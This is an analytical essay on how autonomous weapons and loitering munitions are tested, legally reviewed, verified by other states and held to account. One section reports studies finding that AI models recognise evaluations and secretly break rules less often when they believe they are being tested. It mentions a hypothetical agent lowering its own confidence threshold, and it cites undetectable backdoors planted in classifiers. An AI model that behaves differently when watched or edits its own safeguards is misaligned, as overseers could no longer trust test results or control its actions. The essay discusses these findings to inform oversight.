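Before an army decides how many weapons to launch between checks, it needs to know how often their software makes errors and whether they are legal. It is supposed to find out through testing and legal review before the weapons reach a battlefield. Both procedures developed around weapons like shells and mines, which can stay the same for decades, while the software in a loitering munition may change every few weeks.

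### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a state must also review a drone it buys from abroad. The reviewers are usually military lawyers, who consult engineers, doctors and officers. They compare the maker's specifications, the test results and the planned instructions for use with the state's legal obligations. No outside body checks their conclusion, and the state need not publish it.

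According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, reviewers judge a weapon by its normal use, as expected at the time of the review. They don't have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully. This standard is sensible for a rifle, but it leaves most out-of-scope behaviour of learned software unreviewed. Lawyers can narrow this gap by approving a weapon only for the conditions in which the army tested it. If they approved a munition only for open country, a commander would have to request another review before sending it over a port.

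Article 36 binds China, Russia, Britain and France, but not the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran or Türkiye, which never ratified the protocol. The United States reviews its weapons anyway, a policy that *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) dates to 1974, three years before the protocol. According to the United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the expert group on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none.

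### What a clean test proves

Suppose the army tests its munition 3,000 times and it never attacks the wrong object. The true error rate may be zero, or it may be so low that 3,000 trials happened to miss it. If the rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

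If a weapon makes no errors in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 error-free trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would be free of errors. A weapon with this perfect test record could still make about ten wrong attacks in 10,000, on average. The army would need three million error-free trials to lower the bound to one in a million. A single error in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

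Even this modest assurance depends on assumptions that are easy to break. The table shows the highest error rate consistent with 3,000 error-free trials under different conditions.

| What the army tested and used | Highest error rate | Expected errors in 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 independent trials, with use in the same mix of conditions | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30 scenes, each flown 100 times with nearly identical results | About 1 in 10 | About 1,000 |
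| 3,000 trials in open country, then a tenth of all attacks near ports | About 1 in 10 | About 1,000 |
| 3,000 trials of the previous software version | No bound from the trials alone | Unknown |

Repeating a flight over the same scene adds little information if the software receives nearly the same image each time. In the second row, the army effectively has 30 trials.

The port example is a case of distribution shift. Trials in open country place no limit on the error rate near ports, so in the worst case every attack there goes wrong. Testing where the system will be used is therefore much more useful than adding trials in familiar places. Another 300 error-free trials, this time near ports, would cut the expected number of errors in the worst case from about 1,000 to below 20. But the army has to know that it will fight near ports, and an enemy who learns where the army tested has a reason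 to fight elsewhere.

### When an update makes the test out of date

The army's error count applies only to the software version it tested, so strictly speaking the count starts again after every update. The old results remain useful if engineers can show that the update could not have affected targeting, as with a new battery display. They can rarely show this after retraining, because the model uses the same weights for every task.

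Testing a version can also take longer than making the next one, as Wood and Hamilton note. If the army can fly 100 trials a day, 3,000 trials take a month. If the makers release a version every two weeks, each version is out of date before its test is half finished. The army must then field software it has not finished testing or keep using software that the enemy's new camouflage may already defeat. Delaying an update can also lead to civilian deaths if the update corrects a tendency to mistake ambulances for armoured carriers.

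A partial solution is to record the sensor data from every trial and run each new version of the software on the recordings overnight. This quickly shows whether an update has damaged an old ability. It cannot show how different decisions by the weapon would have changed the flight, because the recorded data stay the same whichever way the munition turns. The recordings also become less useful if engineers train the software on them, because it may then do well on those scenes without having improved elsewhere.

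Even a fresh test becomes less reliable when the makers can submit many versions. Suppose the army accepts any version that completes 3,000 new trials without an error, and every version has a true error rate of 12 in 10,000. A single version has about a 3 per cent chance of passing. If the makers submit twenty, the chance that at least one passes is about 42 per cent, even though all twenty are equally prone to error. Reviewers therefore need to see the failed versions as well as the one that passed.

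Wood and Hamilton argue that review should run alongside development. If reviewers find a defect only at the end, the makers also have to correct every later version built on the faulty one. They propose that armed forces place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to advise them on request. That would probably catch many problems earlier. But advisers who have helped design a weapon for two years may be reluctant to reject it, so someone else should make the final decision.

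### What simulation and proof can add

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. Testers can simulate flights past hospitals and funerals, which no army could safely arrange in a field trial, and can run the old and new versions on the same flights to see where they differ. But the 3/n bound then applies only to the failure rate in simulation. If the simulator has no harbour radars, even a million flights without a failure don't show how the munition would respond to one.

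The danger is greatest when engineers test software in the simulator used to train it. The software that learned to aim at generators instead of launchers would pass every test there. A separate team could build a second simulator, which would be less likely to contain the same mistake. Testers can also fly a few hundred of the simulated missions for real and compare the results, although this checks only the situations that somebody thought to include.

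In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that software has a certain property for every input in a defined set. The method needs no sample of trials, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply. It suits the separate guard program that keeps a warhead from arming outside its area, because that property is easy to state.

Engineers can also prove some things about learned software. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Those networks received only a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could write "the other aircraft is straight ahead" as a formula. Nobody can write a formula that covers every possible picture of an ambulance. Engineers can prove that small changes to the pixels of one picture will not alter its label, but this does not cover an ambulance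 seen through smoke from a new angle. They lack a precise statement of what to prove, so faster proof software would not solve this problem. The proof that a warhead cannot arm outside its area also assumes that the navigation system reports the right position.

### Software that can recognise a test

Testing also relies on software behaving the same way in a test as it will in use. An image recogniser may respond differently to simulated pictures because they look different, without recognising that it is being tested. A general-purpose agent can work out from its instructions and files that nothing real depends on its answer.

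In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Those models are now more than a year old and later ones are far more capable, so the best models today may well score higher.

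Recognising a test matters only if it changes the agent's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, examined how often models secretly broke rules. Models did so less often when their written reasoning included the belief that they were in a test, and more often when the researchers removed that belief.

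If an agent recognised that it was being tested, a clean record may therefore show only how it behaves in tests. The headquarters agent that lowered its confidence threshold might have left it alone in a trial with obviously invented place names. Testers could make recognition harder by using the files from a past operation, with their real clutter and deadlines, or by mixing test tasks into ordinary work and keeping the results out of any actual strike. Neither method is certain to deceive the agent. For systems like this, permissions that limit what the agent can edit, and that it cannot change, offer better protection than a long record of good conduct.

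### Which changes need a new review

The GGE on LAWS tried to define when a modified weapon must be reviewed again. Its December draft set the threshold at a "significant impact" on the targeting functions or the anticipated effects. By September 2026 the text used "substantial". Belgium and Mexico had concerns about that word. The United Kingdom proposed "material", because lawyers who review weapons already know that standard, and Mozambique also thought it would be clearer. Other delegations wanted to delete the sub-paragraph or merge it with the duty to review new weapons. Ukraine, Spain, Peru and Panama wanted to keep it, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine argued that the two duties differ because one covers new weapons and the other covers changes to weapons an army already has.

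The choice of word matters less than the dispute suggests, because all three words make the duty depend on the impact of a change. With retrained software, an army learns the impact only by testing it, so an official who has to decide beforehand whether an update is "material" is guessing. States could instead require a standard set of tests after any change to the software's weights. They could then require a full legal review if the results differ by more than a fixed amount, or if the army wants to use the weapon on new targets or in new places.

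They would also have to choose which earlier version to compare the new one with. Suppose each update raises the error rate by 2 per cent of its previous value, which most people would call immaterial. After 26 updates, a year's worth at one every two weeks, the rate is 67 per cent higher. This increase would trigger a review if each version were compared with the last one that lawyers approved, but not if it were compared only with its immediate predecessor.

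Delegates also disagreed about testing. The December draft called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. By the last session, the chair's text no longer contained "realistic". Australia wanted it restored because realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Mexico agreed that tests should reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Ukraine said that a simulation must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom doubted that simulations are always necessary, since an army may be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways. Spain was content to mention testing and evaluation without more detail.

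The ICRC suggested testing in "representative" conditions, and Singapore, Panama and Mexico supported it. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security added that deleting the word "variable" before "environments" would allow tests in a narrow range of places unlike those where the army uses the weapon. "Representative" is the better word because the 3/n bound depends on the mix of conditions tested. A highly detailed simulator can still omit places where the weapon will be used, such as fishing ports.

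### The Pentagon's directive

The United States has one of the most detailed public procedures for autonomous weapons. Its legal review resembles the one in Article 36, but a separate Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires testing and approval by senior officials. The directive, which replaced a 2012 version, sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful, particularly those that lead to "unintended engagements".

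The 2012 definition of that term, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend as targets. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allows. The definition is useful for out-of-scope behaviour. The strike at the filling station would probably qualify, because the commander never intended to burn the bystanders. The directive lists jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

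Under the directive, makers must test a system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. After a change to the system, they must repeat tests to check that its safety features still work. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The early review lets officials reject an idea before anyone has spent heavily on it.

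The procedure has gaps. Some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from missiles, do not need senior approval. The Patriot batteries of 2003 did a similar job. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

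The directive also sets no acceptable error rate or minimum number of trials, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the policy would classify headquarters software such as AI agents that plan and carry out several steps for a commander. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would bring the agent with the editable threshold under review, along with much other software.

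The 2023 revision mainly made the procedure easier to follow. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but set no major new limits on development. A larger change may be coming, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterward. Wood and Hamilton still treated the 2023 version as current on 23 September, after the deadline had passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new one by early December.

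The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is meant to speed up the use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But it also contains two ideas that would help with testing and reviewing software that changes. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which a test in familiar conditions cannot establish. And it directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would let armies review updates they might otherwise not know about.

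Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the existing review process a legal requirement and specify criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records could correct overly favourable test results because they come from actual military use. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for the office that is supposed to check these systems, and a duty to test against adaptive enemies would have little effect without funding for the trials.

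### Reviews that outsiders cannot see

The usual objection to national reviews is that the government that wants the weapon also decides, in secret, whether it is acceptable. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have rejected many unsafe designs or none. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have asked for transparent reviews.

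Governments can answer that they have their own reasons to be careful, because a weapon that attacks the wrong object may kill their own soldiers, as the Patriots did. This is a good reason to expect thorough tests of whether a weapon can recognise friendly aircraft, but a weaker one to expect equally thorough tests of how it behaves near foreign hospitals, because the people at risk there have no influence over the army's budget.

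Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because an enemy that knew the conditions in which a munition fails would know how to defeat it. The December draft therefore encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, while allowing for national security and commercial secrets. The United Kingdom considered this the most valuable part of the sub-paragraph on legal reviews, because sharing practices can build international confidence in the standards states apply.

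States could share quite a lot about their testing and reviews without exposing a particular weapon, including how many independent trials they require, how they choose test sites, which changes trigger a new review and whether the reviewers can stop a purchase. If one army requires 3,000 trials in each environment and another tests "as appropriate", the difference is informative even if neither names a munition. A shared test method would also help smaller states that buy drones abroad and cannot afford thousands of trials. They could ask the seller for results in a standard form and then test the conditions that matter most to them.

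Allies would find this exchange easiest. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, found that the American, British and NATO principles for military AI are similar in intent and scope. About 60 states have also endorsed a 2023 American-sponsored declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Rivals have less reason to be candid, and a published procedure does not prove that an army follows it. The exchange would mostly improve reviews in states that already want to do them well. If a state approves whatever its generals request, other governments would need some way to check its conduct from outside.

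## Checking that other states comply

Verification, which means checking whether other states keep an agreement, has worked best for objects that are large, slow to build and easy to tell apart. Inspectors have much less to examine when a rule covers how a weapon behaves. Other states mainly want to know what the weapon will do, but most of the available evidence is about its past behavior.

### Counting ships and missiles

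Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in treaties that had no inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspections were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. Britain's Admiralty thought a rival might hide a small excess in tonnage but not a large one. The same governments never agreed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. During the Cold War, satellites did much of the monitoring that spies had done before. Talks on freezing American and Soviet missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellite surveillance had improved.

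The missiles in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces were hard to monitor because their launchers could move at night. The two governments therefore accepted inspections, but the banned SS-20 looked just like the permitted SS-25 from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts solved this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the readings differed. Experts on either side could check such a measurement against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens.

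Ships and missiles also change slowly, so an inspector who counts a hundred missiles can be fairly sure that there are still about a hundred a few days later. But a check of drone software can be out of date within a day, because technicians can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one with a laptop.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known outside attempt to establish whether a weapon had chosen its own targets was inconclusive. In 2020 Libya's government, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo there, reported that Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries a warhead and dives onto its target. The panel added that the autonomous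 systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

The panel's wording does not establish that a machine decided to kill, although some newspapers treated this as the first known case. The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon made any given attack, and "remotely engaged" fits a human pilot at least as well as a computer program. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one at the time. According to KPBS (2021), operators can fly the Kargu-2 manually or let it operate autonomously. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) calls the episode a "possible use" of autonomous weapons and notes that the panel did not say for certain that they killed anyone. A press account in the ICRC's casebook attributes "significant casualties" among Haftar's forces to the drones, but in the panel's text that phrase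 seems to refer to those forces' Pantsir air-defence systems. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone could strike autonomously.

The panel was good at tracing objects. It established that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya and recorded the delivery as a Turkish violation of the embargo. It reconstructed the secret voyage of a cargo ship, the *Bana*, from a gap in the ship's tracking signal, a fuel receipt from Tripoli and the testimony of three crew members. The choice of a target leaves no such evidence outside the weapon and its control station. Investigators find the same wreckage whether a pilot or software steered a quadcopter into a truck. The public evidence still does not show who or what chose the targets in Libya.

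### What an inspector could learn from the hardware

An inspector with access to a base could learn more than the panel did, but little of it from a weapon's shape. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) notes that a vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a radio link for a remote operator is presumably meant to act alone. But a radio link does not prove that anyone uses it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be simple to verify, because most of them have no room for people. Such a ban would now prohibit weapons that both armies in Ukraine rely on every day.

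Hardware sets outer limits on what a weapon can do, and inspectors can check those limits by measuring its fuel, weighing its warhead, counting the munitions and testing a mechanical timer. The limits that best contain an unforeseen fault are therefore also among the easiest for another state to check. For example, a treaty could allow each member 500 munitions of a certain size, each with thirty minutes of fuel, and inspectors could check the declared stocks much as they once checked missiles. Undeclared stocks would be harder to find, because people can assemble small drones in a workshop from parts that anyone can buy.

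### What an inspector could learn from the software

To check a drone's software, inspectors first have to know that the drone is running the file its owners showed them. They can use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same one. If the fingerprint of the software in the drone matches that of the declared file, the two files are the same. The comparison takes minutes, but the result is only valid until somebody installs different software.

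Inspectors would have to show that the software has no autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann consider this "virtually impossible", and too intrusive for any state to accept. Programmers can encrypt a function or disguise it as something else, and the owners can keep the autonomous version in another building. Code is hard for an outsider to read even when it is well documented and nothing is hidden in it.

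The learned part of the software is harder still to check, because nobody wrote its weights by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods are not mature enough to give conclusive evidence that AI experts would generally accept. Researchers can study a network for months with full access, but an arms inspector would have only a few days, and the host might be hiding something.

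Many of these researchers study language models far larger than the image recogniser in a munition, so a fuller account of how the recogniser works may be possible. Even with a perfect account, inspectors could not predict what the weapon will do, because they would know which label the network gives to any picture but not which pictures the camera will take in the next war. Interpretability is more useful for finding particular faults. If inspectors discovered that a network recognised tanks partly by the sand underneath them, they could predict errors on grass. If they found no such fault, the network could still have one.

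Inspectors would often learn more by running the model than by reading its weights. They could bring pictures that the host had never seen, watch the host's computer label them, and count the errors without receiving a copy of the weights. If the model labelled 3,000 independent pictures correctly, its error rate on pictures of that kind would probably be below 1 in 1,000, by the same calculation used for test flights. But this assumes the host has not prepared the model for the inspection. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a hidden trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find. A model with such a trigger could label every test picture correctly and still change its answer when a picture contains a signal that only its owners know.

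The inspected state's own test records would show which conditions its army had tried, and so which failures its commanders had reason to expect. But that state chooses which records to show. It could deposit a digital fingerprint of every software version before testing it, so that inspectors would notice if the results for failed versions were missing. Even from complete records, inspectors would learn little about how the weapon would behave in a place where nobody had flown it, such as a fishing port.

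### A sealed record of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to verify a treaty that bans weapons from choosing their own targets but allows remotely controlled ones. Since inspectors cannot show that a weapon is unable to act alone, they would check after a particular attack whether a person had ordered it, rather than judge the weapon's software.

Suppose an army flies an armed drone from a console in a command post. The console records the pictures and data the operator sees, the commands the operator gives, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, which might come from physical keys required to operate the weapon. When the operator orders an attack, the system saves the data leading up to the order, and the army keeps this record. A "glass box", so named because its design is public, stores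 only the record's digital fingerprint and the time of the order. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically check the boxes and collect the fingerprints. A spy who stole the collection would learn nothing about the attacks, because the records cannot be reconstructed from their fingerprints.

A second glass box, mounted on the drone, records when the drone fires and receives the fingerprint from the box on the console. If the fingerprint arrived and the order came before the shot, the drone was in contact with that console and the order could have caused the shot. If another government later alleges that the drone acted alone, the organisation asks the army for the record and recalculates its fingerprint. If anyone has altered even one bit of the record, the new fingerprint will not match the original.

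If both sides in Libya had used such boxes, investigators could have asked for the record of a particular strike. A matching record would have been good evidence that a person had ordered the strike. A missing record would have raised suspicion, though a broken box or an unregistered drone could also have explained it.

The fingerprint proves that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was true when the army made it. An army could play an old video into the console and have an operator press the button. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, so they aim for evidence that is hard to forge. A genuine record may also show very little human judgement, for instance if an operator approves ten strikes a minute.

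Gubrud suggests opening some records at random as well as after complaints. If operators approved 40 of 2,000 attacks without looking at the picture, opening 50 random records would give about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40, and opening 150 would raise this to about 96 per cent. Random checks would miss any attack without a fingerprint, because inspectors can only draw from attacks the army recorded. To find attacks without fingerprints, they would need outside evidence, such as wreckage or witnesses.

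The scheme also works better for drones that fire a missile and return with their glass box than for loitering munitions, which destroy theirs on impact. A loitering munition would have to transmit its data before it strikes, often through jamming. The weapons under discussion in the UN talks may also lawfully choose their own targets, so the human order may come hours before the strike. For the munition at the filling station, the record would show that the commander set a reasonable area, time and target type. It would not show the fifty minutes the munition spent following the truck, unless the munition had sent back data during the flight.

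The record would be more useful for such weapons if the army also deposited a fingerprint of the mission parameters at launch and the munition transmitted a fresh one just before it struck. If the two differed, the munition or somebody else must have changed the parameters during the flight. The comparison would detect the munition that added a coastguard radar to its target list, provided the transmission got through.

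These records don't show what a system will do next. A weapon could carry out a thousand properly authorised attacks and still have a fault that first appears when the army moves to a different coast. An army could use its own records to estimate how often its weapons go wrong in the places where it has used them, but other states could not, because they would hold only the fingerprints of those records.

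### What inspectors learn and enemies can use

Governments often refuse inspections even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state could use the information to win a war or an arms race.

The first requirement depends on how quickly a state could cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly and another rewards it for not doing so. If we leave out a factor that discounts future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly when

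[a + m(1 − a)] × R ≥ a × G − c

Here a is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and m is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward the state loses if the other side finds out, G is what it gains from the new weapon, and c is the cost of the programme. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 20, G is 50 and c is 2. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success, monitoring has to detect at least 25 per cent of attempts. That minimum rises to 50 per cent if the chance of success is 30 per cent, and to about 83 per cent if it is 40 per cent.

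For battleships, *a* was very small, so spies were enough. For a drone that needs only new software, *a* is large and *m* is small. The model also assumes that the other side learns of a successful programme at once. That is reasonable for a nuclear test, but an army could keep new software secret until a war began. The prospects for a treaty on software are therefore worse than the formula suggests.

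A state can make its compliance easier to check by admitting inspectors, but inspections can also expose information that leaves it less secure. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had the weapons. Britain opposed inspections in the 1930s because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

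The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty found a way to make inspections reveal less. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments knew this would miss some violations but judged that it would catch enough.

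The evidence an inspector needs to check learned software can also help an enemy defeat it. A Soviet inspector who knew which shed held a missile could not use that knowledge to make the missile miss. But someone with a copy of a recogniser's weights can test millions of paint patterns on a computer until one hides a tank, then paint real tanks that way. An enemy could also learn from the army's test records where the weapon fails. Counts of munitions are safer to share because they reveal much less, and fingerprints of attack records reveal almost nothing until there is a complaint.

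Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent monitor could ease the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complies. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the experience in Iraq makes that harder. A sealed computer could instead run the inspectors' pictures through the host's model and release only the score, but both sides would then have to trust the computer. Fujimoto and Benz argue that weapons verification would need a computing system that every participating state trusts with sensitive measurements, and that building one would be unprecedented.

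### Monitoring chips and computing power

Researchers have made more progress on verifying agreements about the largest AI models, whose developers need data centres full of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm that a state's declared uses of its chips are accurate and rule out large undeclared uses. The working paper describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that log what they run, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and espionage.

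A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors continuously monitor chip use at declared sites, partly by measuring power, heat and network traffic. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips, so that inspectors could tell whether a site was running a finished model, which is permitted, or training a new one, which is prohibited. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because hidden data centres would be difficult to detect. It also warns that verification may be very hard to protect against highly capable AI systems working for the inspected state.

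These methods work only when AI development uses a lot of computing power, and weapons software needs little. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Suppose a large developer uses 5,000 chips for 90 days, or 450,000 chip-days. An army might train a model to recognise vehicles on eight chips in two days, or 16 chip-days. That is about 0.004 per cent as much, too little for a power meter at a large data centre to detect. The army could also do the work on a few office computers.

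Once engineers have trained the recogniser, it runs on a small processor like those in phones and security cameras. Manufacturers sell so many of these that tracking them would mean tracking much of the electronics trade. An inspector also cannot attach a power meter to a munition in flight. Fujimoto and Benz nevertheless propose research into computing limits for military AI, hypothesising that computing power is more closely tied to risk there than in AI generally. This may be true of large models that help to plan campaigns, but it is unlikely for munitions because small detectors can do very well, as one did in the landmine comparison by Lekhak and colleagues.

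Some of the proposed methods could still help with weapons. Many phones check at start-up that their software carries the maker's digital signature, a feature called secure boot. A chip in a drone could similarly block any software whose fingerprint the army had not deposited, and log which version was running during each attack. But the army could replace the chip, so inspectors would need tamper-proof seals and regular visits.

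Verification is more promising for the headquarters agents that prepare target lists than for munitions, because the largest models run on the kind of chips these proposals cover. But one headquarters uses so little computing power that its use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues think only two of their six methods, the features inside chips and the devices that intercept data between chips, might verify rules on such small deployments of large models. Neither method is ready for use against a state determined to cheat.

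Whistleblowers and spies can expose a weapons program regardless of how many chips it uses. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would require extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal. That remains plausible for a large autonomous aircraft or a swarm designed to attack warships. It is less convincing for small drones, because manufacturers in Ukraine have developed their guidance software during a war, when one more test flight attracts no attention.

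### Treaties that work without inspectors

Agreements can hold even when verification is weak. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers, although none of these bans has any means of checking compliance. The ban on blinding lasers dates from 1995, before any army had used them in war, and Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* treats it as a rare success in preventing a weapon. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require states to report on the banned weapons they are destroying, but a group of non-governmental organisations does much of the practical monitoring and publishes its own findings.

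The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining. States failed to agree on verification, which Fujimoto and Benz attribute to the variety of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of the necessary skills, and the overlap between civilian and military research. They expect verification to be even harder for military AI, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

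The bans that states respect have two advantages over the ban on biological weapons. The armies that gave up the weapons did not value them much, and a violation would usually be visible. Surgeons can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet, and a mine in a field is easy to identify as a banned weapon even if nobody knows who laid it. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory from the outside.

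A rule about a weapon's behaviour has neither advantage. Autonomy helps armies overcome jamming, so they have a strong reason to keep it. And when a munition destroys a bus, an outsider cannot tell whether the software misread an image, an operator picked the wrong vehicle, or a commander wanted the bus destroyed. The expert group's rule on foreseeable effects is especially hard to check, because it depends on what those who launched the weapon could have anticipated. If journalists documented two hundred strikes and found that thirty had hit civilian vehicles, that would be good evidence that something was wrong, but it would not show whether anyone had broken this rule.

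Rules on behaviour are commonly recommended and suit software better than rules on objects do, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. Project Ploughshares favours restrictions on behaviour and operational use for new military technologies. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a UNIDIR study of AI that supports military decisions, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) leave open whether future agreements should regulate objects or behaviour. They expect voluntary norms and standards to be easier to achieve in the short term than binding treaties, but concede that these may be hard to verify and enforce.

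A treaty could reduce this problem by adding duties that are easier to check. Members could agree to register their weapons, deposit a fingerprint for every attack, and open the record when another member presents credible evidence of a wrongful strike. An inspector can check whether a fingerprint exists and the record matches it without judging what the software was likely to do. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can be treated as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement can also make the refusal itself a breach. Under that rule, a state that withheld the record of the strike on the bus would be in breach even if nobody found out why the munition targeted it.

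## Who answers for an act nobody foresaw

Even with a complete record of an attack, governments and courts have to decide who answers for it. Suppose a commander learns that a company of tanks is moving along a dirt road. The commander launches eight loitering munitions, authorized to attack tanks on a ten-kilometre stretch of the road for one hour, and an operator watches from a command post. Two of the munitions dive on a convoy of ambulances and kill nine patients and medics. Investigators later find that the software had learned to label evenly spaced vehicles in a cloud of dust as tanks. Testers had flown it past ambulances many times without an error, but only past one or two at a time, on paved roads. Those who might have to answer include the engineer who trained the software at a private company, the official who approved the weapon, the commander, the operator and the state.

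Similar questions already arise in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the area selected for the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In July 2026 a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The Asser Institute's summary of the article (2026) identifies it as a Russian drone with an Nvidia chip.

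### The state

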